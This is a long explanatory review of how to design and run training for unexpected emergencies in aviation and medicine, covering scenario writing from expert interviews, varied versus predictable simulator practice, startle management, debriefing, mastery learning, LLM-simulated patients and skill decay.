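For decades, airline pilots returned to the simulator at regular intervals to repeat a largely fixed list of manoeuvres. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, published a manual for a different approach, evidence-based training. An airline that adopts it studies accident reports, pilots' incident reports and flight recordings to find out what crews of a given kind of aircraft have trouble with. It then writes scenarios about those problems.

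Such records are plentiful. NASA runs a confidential scheme for reporting aviation incidents in the United States, and *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* describes a keyword search of 38,655 reports from 2012 to 2022. The search found language about startle or surprise in 2,642 of them (6.8%). A scenario writer can quickly find hundreds of real cases this way. But the percentage is a poor guide to how often crews are surprised, because reporting is voluntary and a surprised pilot may not use the keywords.

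*Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect*, from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, gives a much higher figure for accidents. Analysts judged that surprise had made the outcome worse in over 70% of the accidents they reviewed, though they knew how each flight had ended. They also found that almost anything could cause the surprise, including the autopilot, a colleague's actions or an instruction from air traffic control. They concluded that training has to be general enough to carry over to other events.

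Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, reach a similar view for a different reason. Modern aircraft can get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each. As automation prevents more of the familiar failures, the remaining ones are likely to be rarer and less alike. Training only for past incidents will therefore leave pilots unprepared for many future ones, unless the scenarios teach something that also applies to them.

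### Asking experts what they noticed

Incident records often omit the information a scenario writer needs most. A report may record that a crew diverted because of smoke in the cabin, but not how they worked out where the smoke was coming from.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, expect and decide as they work. One of these, the critical decision method, grew out of Gary Klein's interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks an experienced person to choose one difficult incident, then goes over it with them several times. On the first pass, the person tells the story. On the second, the two build a timeline and mark each point at which the person made a decision or came to see the situation differently. The interviewer then asks what the person saw or heard at each point, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered.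 On the last pass, the interviewer asks what a novice might have done, and whether the decision would have changed if some detail had been different. Researchers used this method to draw out the neonatal nurses' unwritten signs of infection.

More general interview questions help to choose scenario topics but reveal fewer cues. For *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022), two researchers interviewed 50 American airline pilots for about an hour each. The surprises the pilots named most often were failures of aircraft systems, such as engines, hydraulics and landing gear, followed by hazards such as icing and wakes, and then the behaviour of crew members and passengers. Airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures, so practising for an event does not seem to stop it from being a surprise.

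The pilots said that when no procedure fit, they adapted one they knew, reasoned from their knowledge of the aircraft's systems, or drew on a similar past event. Most thought pilots handled the unexpected well, although the interviews could not test that. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (*Human Factors*, May 2026) addresses similar questions: which events pilots find most unexpected, how they manage them, and how training could improve.

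What scenario writers can learn from interviews also depends on whom they interview. General Aviation News (2025) reports that researchers at Griffith University in Australia interviewed 18 experienced pilots who had come through real emergencies. The researchers credited emotional stability, improvisation and knowledge of the aircraft's systems, as well as training and standard procedures. But they did not interview anyone who had handled an emergency badly, so they could not tell whether such pilots had lacked the same qualities. Scenario writers should also interview people who initially misread the situation, because their mistakes suggest which false leads to include.

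### From an interview to a finished scenario

One of the pilots Cruit and colleagues interviewed had experienced an electrical fire before, and so worked out that one was causing the smoke. The invented example below shows how an interviewer could turn such a memory into a scenario.

Suppose a pilot is cruising at night when a cockpit display flickers and recovers. A few minutes later, the cabin crew reports haze near the front galley, where an oven is heating meals. The first officer blames the oven and wants to wait. The pilot decides the smoke is electrical and turns back towards the nearest airport.

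When the interviewer asks why, the pilot can at first say only that it felt electrical. Asked how it differed from oven smoke, the pilot remembers that the cabin crew described a smell like hot plastic and that the haze stayed after they switched the oven off. Going back over the timeline, the pilot realises that the flickering display was the first sign. The pilot thinks a newer colleague would have waited for the air to clear. The pilot would have carried on to the destination if it had cleared within a couple of minutes.

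The writer now has a set of cues, a tempting wrong answer, and a decision the crew must make before they can be certain.

| What the pilot recalled | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| A display flickered before anyone saw smoke | A display blinks once during a busy radio exchange, and the instructor does not mention it |
| The oven offered an easy explanation | An actor playing a flight attendant mentions the oven when first reporting the haze |
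| The smell was like hot plastic | The actor describes the smell only if the pilots ask about it |
| The haze remained after the oven was off | The actor reports no change if the pilots check again |
| Turning back could not wait for certainty | The nearest airport is 15 minutes behind and the destination is 50 minutes ahead |

The simulator does not need to produce the smell, since the real pilot also heard about it from someone else. Trainees have to think to ask, and the instructor can record whether they ask.

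The writer also needs to settle the correct answer before anyone flies the scenario. In this version, wiring behind a panel is burning and the crew should turn back promptly. Other experienced pilots should then work through the scenario without knowing the answer. If they disagree about what to do, the cues may be too ambiguous to judge a trainee by.

A second version opens the same way, but the oven really is the source. The display does not flicker, the haze smells of burnt food, and it clears once the oven is off. Without this version, trainees could do well by treating any haze as an electrical fire.

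### Learning from experts' choices with ShadowBox

Klein's ShadowBox method lets trainees practise on material like this without a simulator. A trainee reads the scenario up to a decision point, ranks several possible actions and writes down the reasons for the ranking. At other points, the trainee might rank what information to seek first. The trainee then sees how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The experts give their rankings and reasons once, in advance, so they don't need to attend the training.

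In the smoke scenario, a trainee might rank "wait for the haze to clear" first and "turn back while investigating" third. The experts' rankings would show that they disagreed with the trainee, but their reasons would be more useful. They might explain that the display had flickered before anyone noticed the haze, a detail the trainee had read but dismissed as unimportant.

Klein and his colleagues tested the method with military trainees and measured how much closer the trainees' rankings moved to the experts'. They reported gains after sessions as short as half a day. This shows that trainees can quickly learn to choose more like experts on paper, but not that they would notice the same cues amid the noise and workload of a real event, or that the experts' choices were the best available. Where a case has a known outcome, an instructor can compare both the trainee's and the experts' choices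 with it.

### When familiar emergencies arrive in unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams studied how well ordinary drills prepare pilots to recognise an emergency. In an experiment published in 2013, they tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator on a stall, an engine failure and wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can leave an aircraft with too little lift near the ground.

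According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency when it appeared as it did in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances unlike the usual drills, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, and their actions varied much more between pilots.

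The same pilots took both tests, so the errors are hard to explain by a lack of technique or ignorance of the procedures. Geven argued that the usual drills don't give pilots practice at recognising an emergency in its many possible forms. An airline that tested these pilots only on the usual drills would have concluded they were fully prepared.

An earlier NASA experiment found a similar gap between well-practised and less familiar emergencies. Gawron and Jones (2002), in *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report*, compared five groups of eight newly hired airline pilots. One group had taken upset-recovery courses in the classroom and simulator, one had flown aerobatics, one had done both, and one had done neither. The fifth had trained in an aircraft equipped to imitate upsets in flight.

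All 40 pilots recovered from a wind-shear upset, including those who had taken no upset course, probably largely because airlines already trained pilots for wind shear. They did worse with other upsets. Few knew that banking the aircraft can help lower a nose that is too high. Very few thought of using more power on one side than the other to stop a roll caused by a rudder or aileron fault. Their recoveries from stalls caused by ice were also inadequate. Being good at wind-shear recovery evidently did not give pilots the principles they needed for the other recoveries.

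### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Unfamiliar emergencies may be harder for reasons other than surprise, such as more difficult flying. To isolate the effect of surprise, Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017).

The pilots first had a briefing and practised recovering from eight upsets. For the expected stall, the researchers told them it would come as they crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they misled the pilots into thinking that the stall exercises were over and a new part of the experiment, about sensory illusions, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked each pilot to rate their sickness on a scale posted beside the throttles. While the pilot was looking down, a 75-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and the aircraft stalled. Half the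 pilots had the expected stall first, and the others had the surprise stall first.

The researchers scored four parts of the recovery procedure from the simulator's data:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who met it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose before making other large control inputs | 16 | 6 |
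| Lowered the nose far enough and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall, and eight met at least two fewer. The pilots also took about two seconds longer to react when surprised, though looking away from the instruments would explain some of that delay. They still recovered every time, and lost only 186 feet more altitude on average.

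Fear does not seem to have been the main cause of the errors. The pilots' ratings of their surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 on a ten-point scale, but their ratings of anxiety did not rise significantly. One pilot said he had had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. This fits the theory that surprised people have to replace their current explanation of events before they can use a procedure they know.

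Many pilots missed parts of the procedure even when they expected the stall. The pilots had practiced too little to become proficient, so the experiment can't show whether more drilling would have helped. Casner's study of Boeing 747 pilots is better evidence on that question because those pilots performed the familiar drills correctly but still made errors when the circumstances changed. Landman and colleagues recommended adding surprise to training and quoted ICAO's advice to vary the type of event and its timing.

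### Predictable and varied practice compared

Some of the same researchers then tested that advice with 20 other airline pilots and published the results in 2018. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with a propeller on each wing, which behaved differently from the airliners they flew at work.

They had to learn to control the aircraft when one engine produces more thrust than the other. The imbalance swings the nose and rolls this aircraft towards the weaker engine, so the pilot needs both the rudder and the ailerons, the wing panels that control roll. Both work less well as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, even full rudder and aileron cannot hold the aircraft level if the good engine is at high power. Adding power then makes the roll worse, so the pilot has to fly faster or reduce power on the good engine.

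Both groups flew 14 short practice runs, which took about 30 minutes in all. There were six takeoffs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with a rudder fault and four low passes with an engine failure. The groups differed in how they practised:

- Pilots in the predictable group flew all the runs of one kind before moving to the next. The instructor told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and they often repeated identical runs.
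- Pilots in the varied group changed tasks after every two runs. Their instructor said only that something would go wrong, then explained the fault and the remedy after the first run of each pair. The failures came at different moments and on different sides, with changes in wind, turbulence and visibility.

The main test took place at a different airport, with a shorter runway, trees beyond it and a crosswind. During takeoff, the right engine slowly lost more than half its thrust. Shortly afterwards, the left engine faltered for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but usable, so that the pilots would feel free to adjust the two throttles separately. Later in the flight, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with engine and rudder faults separately but never together, and nobody had taught them how to land with both faults.

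Nine of the 10 pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the 10 in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. Three pilots in that group added power when they lost control of the roll, which made matters worse.

The groups may have differed because of how the pilots used the throttles. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, the varied group had the good engine at 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% for the predictable group. The varied group also used unequal power to steady the aircraft for more of the last part of the flight (46% of the time, compared with 18%). Very few of Gawron and Jones's pilots had thought of this technique.

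Yet the varied group was not significantly quicker to identify either fault in the test. Both groups took a little over 20 seconds to identify the engine failure. The varied group's advantage seems to have come from understanding how the aircraft would behave as it slowed to land, and its pilots rated the events easier to understand.

### Why variation helps

A varied scenario makes trainees work out what has happened. A trainee who is told that an engine has failed can start with the remedy, but one who isn't told has to look at the instruments, form an explanation and check it, as on a real flight.

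Changing the details also helps trainees learn which ones matter. When drills vary which engine fails, when it fails and the wind, only the relationship between speed, power and control stays the same. Trainees are then less likely to learn false patterns, as they can when every engine failure or scripted patient is identical.

Mixing different problems gives trainees practice at choosing a remedy. A student whose exercises all need the same formula can apply it without reading the questions closely, but on a mixed page the student has to decide which formula each question calls for. Similarly, a pilot given six engine failures in a row knows the answer after the first or second, and can respond to the rest without working out what went wrong.

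Varied practice can look worse than predictable practice during training, and in the 2018 experiment the varied group took longer to identify the faults. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen predictable practice, which left eight out of 10 pilots unable to reach the runway. The extra difficulty did not put pilots off, as both groups rated their practice about equally enjoyable.

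### How far the benefit reached

The gap in successful landings was 70 percentage points, which chance alone would seldom produce. But with only 10 pilots in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 86 points. Three pilots in the varied group had lost control of the roll during practice, which may have taught them a memorable lesson. The difference was still statistically significant without those three.

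The groups differed in advance warning, variety and order, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The pilots also took the test in the same simulator soon after practising. They might have forgotten what they learned within a month, or found it less useful in a real aircraft.

The researchers also tested both groups on a surprise unrelated to uneven thrust. From liftoff, the airspeed reading drifted further and further below the true speed. A pilot could detect this by noticing that the aircraft climbed and responded as it would at a much higher speed than the one shown. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the predictable group took 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how surprised they felt or how well they thought they understood the fault.

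This result is weak evidence that varied practice has no general benefit, because such a small test could easily miss one. The figures are compatible with varied practice cutting about 50 seconds from the pilots' times or adding about 15. The experiment shows that the pilots learned a principle and could apply it to a combination of faults they had never seen, but it does not show that they became better at handling every kind of surprise.

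That is still a form of judgment, since the pilots had no procedure to follow for the landing. It went beyond a rehearsed drill but stayed within the subject they had practised. Scenario writers who want to prepare people for unforeseen events should therefore look for principles that apply to many situations. Knowing that controls weaken as an aircraft slows is relevant to stalls, engine failures and damaged rudders, while knowing the order of steps in one checklist helps with only one fault. An AI overseer trained on varied examples of one kind of fault might likewise be no better prepared for another kind.

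### Training for startle

Some trainers have looked for a more general skill, recovering one's composure after a shock. They distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a brief physical reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a lightning strike with a loud bang. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues explain in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* that surprise is a response to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. It can last longer than startle, and may develop into stress and confusion if the person cannot resolve the mismatch.

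*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes an experiment by Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain and human factors researcher. Forty two-person airline crews took part, and about half received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice. The trained crews learned to say a fixed series of callouts when something alarming happened: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, then analyse the problem. The callouts gave them something safe to do while they recovered enough to think.

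Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. In one, ice blocked the airspeed sensors at cruising altitude, the autopilot disconnected and a stall warning sounded briefly. In the other, bad weather delayed the crew, who then received a landing-gear warning on the approach and had to work through it with limited fuel. A score of 3 out of 5 met the FAA's standard for an airline pilot's licence.

| Scenario | Untrained crews' average | Trained crews' average |
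|---|---|---|
| Blocked airspeed sensors at high altitude | 2.67 (9 crews) | 3.72 (11 crews) |
| Landing-gear warning with limited fuel | 2.60 (10 crews) | 3.70 (10 crews) |

The gain was large in both scenarios, even though one began with a sudden shock and the other with slowly building pressure. This result is more encouraging about general skills than the result of the unrelated test in the 2018 experiment. But the trained crews had spent an extra hour in the simulator, and some of their advantage may have come from the extra practice itself. Every crew in both groups eventually recovered. Gillen called for research into how well such training works over longer intervals.

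The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed another technique for regaining composure and trained 40 KLM pilots to use it. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* reports that the trained pilots gathered information and assessed the situation better after unexpected events. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked significantly better than classroom teaching alone, and airlines could fit both into their existing training sessions.

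A calming technique can give a crew time to think, but they need to understand the aircraft well enough to use that time. In Gillen's high-altitude scenario, a crew's performance depended most on whether they correctly identified the problem. Startle training is therefore best combined with varied practice on the principles crews will need once they are calm.

### Adding variation in stages

Variation may help less when a trainee still has to concentrate on basic technique. The pilots in the 2018 experiment had flown more than 8,000 hours on average, so the results do not show when a beginner would be ready for varied scenarios. The researchers left open how much variation to use and when to introduce it, so a cautious instructor can add it gradually.

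The writer first states the principle the scenario should teach, then lists which details affect the correct decision and which do not. In the smoke scenario, the smell and what happens after someone switches off the oven help identify the source, but the time of night and the flight attendant's name do not. The distance to the nearest airport does not help identify the source either, but it does affect whether to turn back.

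Beginners first fly a plain version of the scenario and know what is coming. The instructor points out each cue as it appears and explains what it implies. The beginners repeat this version until they can carry out the procedure without prompting and say why each step makes sense.

The instructor then changes details that do not affect the answer, one or two at a time, so that trainees learn to ignore them. Next, the instructor introduces changes that do affect it, such as making the oven the real source. A useful pattern for this stage, taken from the 2018 experiment, is for the trainee to attempt an unexplained problem, hear the explanation straight away and then try a different version. This keeps some uncertainty in the exercise without letting a beginner repeatedly practise the same misunderstanding.

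Once trainees can handle each problem separately, the instructor stops announcing the problems and mixes them with other emergencies. Some flights should contain no emergency, because trainees who know that every session includes a fault will look for one. The writer should recheck the correct answer after each change to a scenario. For example, turning back may no longer be right if the nearest airport is now 60 minutes away instead of 15.

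When a trainee fails, the instructor should find out why before making the next scenario easier or harder. A trainee who never noticed the flickering display may need a version where it flickers for longer. One who saw it but did not connect it with the smoke needs the principle explained again. One who made the right decision but mishandled the descent needs separate flying practice. The scenario writer should also reserve at least one new combination of faults for testing.

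## Running the sessions: repetition, feedback and refreshers

A good scenario leads trainees to make revealing mistakes. The instructor then has to find out why each mistake happened and give trainees enough practice to correct it. Trainees also have to return before they forget what they learned.

### A crisis session, minute by minute

*Malignant Hyperthermia* (Quick, Murthy and colleagues, 2017) contains a timed script for beginners. The patient is a 12-year-old boy having a hernia repaired. Two trainees act as the anaesthetists, actors play the surgeon and nurse, and an instructor stands nearby.

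| Stage | What happens | What the trainees should do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The monitors look normal, and the instructor announces that 15 minutes have passed since the first cut | Read the monitors |
| First changes | Exhaled carbon dioxide reaches the top of the normal range, the pulse rises and the muscles stiffen, but the actors behave as if all is well | Notice the trend and examine the patient |
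| 5 minutes later | The pulse passes 110 and the temperature nears the top of its normal range; the surgeon says the abdomen feels rigid and asks for more sedation | Ask why the muscles are rigid |
| By 10 minutes | The instructor names the likely condition if nobody else has | Turn off the anaesthetic gas, stop the operation, give pure oxygen and call for help and the antidote |
| End | The manikin improves after treatment, or time runs out | Send the patient to intensive care |

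The surgeon's request makes it easy for the trainees to make a mistake. If they just give more sedation, they treat the rigid abdomen as a routine problem and miss a sign of the disease.

Twenty-four medical students took part in a simulation of malignant hyperthermia after two weeks of anaesthesia training. They usually needed eight to ten minutes to begin recognising the condition, and they noticed the rise in temperature before the rise in carbon dioxide, which had come first. Nobody asked the surgeon to stop. Most turned off the anaesthetic gas last, and some never turned it off, although it was causing the reaction. The students liked the session, but the instructors had not yet tested what they learned.

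*Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* (Neville, de Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar case, run with 15 pairs of trainee anaesthetists. Each pair first had a five-minute briefing on the equipment and the procedures they could carry out. Such a briefing keeps trainees from losing time over an unfamiliar machine. The scenario lasted 25 to 30 minutes on average and the debrief took another 20, so each pair got one attempt at one case in a session of nearly an hour.

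### Finding out what the trainee believed

A student who leaves the gas running may not know that it triggers the reaction. Another may assume that a colleague has turned it off, and a third may be afraid of waking the patient during surgery. The mistake looks the same in each case, but the first student needs a fact, the second needs to communicate better, and the third needs to know how to keep a patient asleep without the gas.

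Rudolph, Simon and colleagues (2006), in *There's No Such Thing as "Nonjudgmental" Debriefing*, described a way to tell such cases apart. The instructor starts from a result, such as a falling oxygen level, identifies the action that led to it, and then asks about the trainee's "frame", the understanding of the situation that made the action seem sensible. To ask about the frame, the instructor says what they saw and why it concerned them, then poses an open question.

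*Debriefing with Good Judgment* (Rudolph, Simon and colleagues, 2007) describes a real debrief. A trainee, called Damon in the paper, had an unresponsive patient and no bag-mask, the hand-squeezed device that pushes air into a patient's lungs. He searched the room for one while the patient's oxygen level fell. In the debrief, the instructor said there might have been other ways to give oxygen and asked Damon how he had seen the situation.

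Damon replied that he had heard the monitor and knew the patient was getting worse. When the instructor asked what else he had considered, he explained that breathing comes before circulation, so he needed the bag-mask first. His mistake was believing that he could not help the patient breathe without that device. The instructor could now teach him the alternatives rather than scold him for missing an alarm he had heard.

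The same questions can expose misunderstandings within a team. In another of their examples, a resuscitation became chaotic because nobody had clearly taken charge. Diana thought she was more or less the leader but worried about seeming bossy, while Eliza wanted her to lead but hesitated to put her on the spot. The instructor suggested announcing "I'll run this event, but you all have to help me." The group could see why this would work because they had just heard what had held Diana and Eliza back.

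The instructor can follow trainees' thinking through a scenario by repeating the question at each turning point. In the malignant hyperthermia case, the instructor might ask what the trainees thought was wrong when the carbon dioxide rose, and then whether the surgeon's remark changed their minds. It helps to ask before revealing the diagnosis, because people who know the answer may remember having suspected it earlier than they did.

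These questions come in the middle of a longer debriefing. *What is simulation-based medical education (SBME) debriefing in prehospital medicine?* describes the usual stages: trainees give their first reactions, summarise events, discuss what they did and why, draw out the main lessons, and apply them to their work. According to *Teaching raters to see*, many instructors now also name the topic before they ask about it, so that trainees don't have to guess where the question is leading.

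Rudolph and her colleagues based their method on research into how professionals reflect on their work and on about 2,000 debriefs of their own, not on a trial against other methods. They found that most instructors became competent after about two days of teaching and practice, but expertise took much longer. They warn that the method works poorly with trainees who are reluctant to contradict a senior person and does not work with the rare trainee who is wilfully negligent.

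### How much debriefs help

Debriefs in general have stronger evidence behind them. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 participants. The average effect was d = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The paper describes the first figure as a 25% improvement because the average person who had a debrief would outperform about 75% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. This does not mean that scores rose by a quarter.

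The average debrief lasted 18 minutes, and longer ones were not clearly better. The effect was about the same with video or similar aids (0.66) as without them (0.62). Debriefs led by a facilitator had a much larger effect than those without one (0.75 compared with 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. Many studies did not assign participants at random. The benefit was larger when people rated the performance (1.07) than when researchers used objective measures (0.58), so the lower figure is probably the safer guide.

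*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) later combined 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79. This is good evidence for holding a debrief, though researchers know less about which kind works best.

### Deliberate practice

A debrief may correct a trainee's understanding, but the trainee still needs another attempt to apply what they learned. Deliberate practice means repeating a well-defined task at a suitable level of difficulty, with careful measurement and feedback after each attempt. Ordinary clinical work often does not provide these conditions.

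In *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results than Traditional Clinical Education?*, McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011) combined 14 studies covering 633 trainees. They compared simulation that included deliberate practice with ordinary clinical teaching or with trainees' own earlier scores. Every study favoured simulation. The overall effect was a correlation of 0.71, which is not directly comparable with the 0.67 for debriefs. Converted to the same scale, it would be a d of about 2, which is very large.

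The benefit may be smaller elsewhere, for several reasons. Four of the 14 studies compared trainees only with their own earlier performance, and most of the 14 tested trainees on simulators or animal models. Three of the review's authors had led seven of the studies between them. The skills were mainly procedures, such as keyhole surgery and inserting catheters, along with listening to the heart and advanced resuscitation. McGaghie and colleagues say that their review did not cover judgment under pressure, and that nobody knew whether deliberate practice suits it.

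### Mastery learning and central lines

In mastery learning, everyone trains until they reach the same standard, however long that takes, whereas a conventional course gives everyone the same amount of training and some learn more than others. Jeffrey Barsuk and his colleagues at Northwestern University used mastery learning to teach doctors to insert central lines, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along these lines, so poor sterile technique can cause a serious infection.

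The course followed four steps:

1. Each trainee inserted a line into a simulator while an assessor scored the attempt against a 27-item checklist.
2. The trainees then had about four hours of teaching and practice, with feedback on the steps they had missed or done badly.
3. They took the test again. An expert panel had set the pass mark at about 79%.
4. Anyone who failed practised further and repeated the test until they passed.

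The first test matters because poor technique can go unnoticed in people with experience. *Should temporary hemodialysis catheter insertion remain a requirement of nephrology residency training?* describes a study in which only 17% of traditionally trained graduates passed a checklist-based test of inserting dialysis catheters. In another study, none of 17 trainees passed, although most had already inserted such catheters in patients.

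A trainee could reach a pass mark of 79% on a 27-item checklist while missing five items, so instructors should make essential steps compulsory. In *Mastery learning improves students skills in inserting intravenous access*, Friederichs, Brouwer and colleagues (2016) set a stricter standard of 20 out of 21 points for a simpler procedure.

*Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (Barsuk, Cohen and Feinglass, 2009) compares infection rates in an intensive care unit before and after 92 doctors took the course. The rate fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). Another intensive care unit in the same hospital, whose doctors had not taken the course, had a rate of 5.03 over the study period.

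The hospital had introduced other precautions, including full-body drapes and a better skin disinfectant, but Relias Media's *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect* dates these to August 2005 and the simulator training to December 2006. The precautions were therefore already in place during the earlier period, although staff may have become better at following them. Trainee doctors inserted 98% of the lines, so training them could plausibly have changed the rate for the whole unit.

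The course also seemed to work at a community hospital, where infections fell from 3.82 to 1.29 per 1,000 catheter-days (Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues, 2014, *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections*). Both studies compared infection rates before and after the training, so other changes in the hospitals could explain some of the improvement.

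Researchers at another hospital randomly assigned trainee doctors to watch a video alone or to watch it and practise on a simulator. *Performance of Medical Residents in Sterile Techniques During Central Vein Catheterization* reports better sterile technique in the simulator group. Infections fell after the hospital introduced simulator training in its medical intensive care unit, but the researchers did not randomise that part of the study, so the evidence that the training improves technique is stronger than the evidence that it prevents infections.

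The savings from fewer infections can also pay for the training. *The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care* cites one study that put the savings from a four-hour course at $700,000 a year.

Central line insertion suits mastery learning unusually well because experts can agree on the steps and an assessor can see whether a trainee follows them. To teach judgment the same way, an instructor would need cases with known answers and a new case for each retest.

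### Which features of training raise skill

*The Literature on Health Care Simulation Education* (Cook, 2013) summarises a review of 289 studies with nearly 20,000 participants. Cook's team looked for features of simulation training that improved trainees' skills. Feedback and repetition helped, as did a range of difficulty, varied cases, training tailored to the individual, and exercises that made trainees think actively. Trainees also learned more when they had more time and when they spread their practice over several sessions.

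The same features seemed to improve care of real patients by a similar amount, but those gains were not statistically significant. Trainers have good reason to use these features to build skill, but the review leaves it uncertain whether patients benefit.

Repetition and detailed feedback compete for time. A full crisis session allows detailed feedback but little repetition, whereas a trainee with a laptop could work through several short cases in the same hour. One sensible arrangement is to use short cases to practise recognising problems and save full sessions for teamwork and decisions under pressure.

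### Simulated patients run by software

Language models make short cases cheaper because a trainee can question a simulated patient without an actor or instructor. In *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students through patient simulation and structured feedback* (2024), Brügge and colleagues had 21 students interview patients played by a language model. Students who also received automated feedback scored higher on the reasoning behind their questions, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

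Cook and colleagues built their own simulated patients for *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (2025). They assessed whether the conversations seemed authentic and whether the feedback was good, but not whether anyone learned from them.

In a larger trial of automated feedback, Giglio and colleagues taught 87 medical students a simulated brain operation (*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, 2025). One group received spoken instructions from software that detected errors, and another heard the same words from a human instructor. In a third group, the instructor used the software's data to tailor advice to each student. The third group performed better than the group taught by the software alone, which suggests that automated measurement can help an instructor without replacing one.

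Automated feedback may also improve only what the software measures. In an earlier study of the same kind of surgery, Fazlollahi and colleagues (2023) found that students coached on safety also moved their instruments more slowly and removed tissue at a lower rate than students without feedback. All four studies measured performance in simulation or the quality of the simulation, so none shows whether the trainees treated real patients better.

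### What fades first

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce measured it in 133 nurses in *Evaluation of staff's retention of ACLS and BLS skills* (2008). Basic life support (BLS) consists mainly of chest compressions and rescue breaths, while advanced cardiac life support (ACLS) adds giving drugs, reading heart rhythms and deciding on treatment.

| Skill | Nurses who passed after 3 months | Nurses who passed after 12 months |
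|---|---|---|
| Basic life support | 63% | 58% |
| Advanced life support | 30% | 14% |

After three months, most of the nurses could no longer meet the advanced standard. A review by Yang and colleagues (2012) found that knowledge and skills in advanced life support decline within six months to a year, and that skills decline faster. A written test may therefore miss the decline in skills, because a nurse can remember the correct treatment and still carry it out badly.

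Pilots showed a different pattern in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), for which Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising failed instruments.

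The pilots' hand flying probably lasted because they had practised it so thoroughly early in their careers, whereas the nurses had learned resuscitation on a course. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. Their results still suggest that an airline should not judge a pilot's readiness by hand flying alone.

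### How often to refresh

In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions every one, three, six or 12 months, then tested them after a year. To be rated excellent, compressions had to be the right speed and depth, with the chest rising fully between them.

| Practice interval | Participants with excellent performance |
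|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| 3 months | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| 6 months | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| 12 months | 7 of 48 (15%) |

Monthly practice of chest compressions was clearly best, although fewer people completed that schedule and those who did may have been unusually motivated. Annual practice left most people below the standard. For this skill, the evidence favours brief monthly sessions over a long annual course.

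Other skills may last longer, especially after mastery learning. When Barsuk's team retested doctors on central lines six months and a year after the course, more than four in five still met the standard. Without a retest, no one would have noticed the doctors who no longer met it, so even a durable skill needs checking.

A debrief alone does not seem to prevent skills from decaying. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (2022), Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues randomly assigned 84 students to a ten-minute debrief or an unrelated reading task after each practice at escaping a simulated fire. About 12 weeks later, the debrief group had lost slightly more skill but regained it slightly faster, and neither difference was statistically significant. They also describe an earlier trial with anaesthetists in which a debrief raised scores by 3.5% six to nine months later, while the comparison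 group's scores did not change.

Checklists can reduce how much people have to remember between refreshers. Neville and colleagues found that pairs with a poster or phone app on malignant hyperthermia averaged 83 out of 95 for technical skill, while pairs without one averaged 74. The groups were small, and all the trainees had attended a class on the condition the week before. A checklist helps only after somebody suspects the right problem, so refreshers should still include practice at recognising it.

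None of these studies establishes how often people should practise crisis judgment. Until there is better evidence, a cautious instructor could test trainees on an unfamiliar case after three months and shorten or lengthen the interval depending on the results.

### Losing a skill while still doing the job

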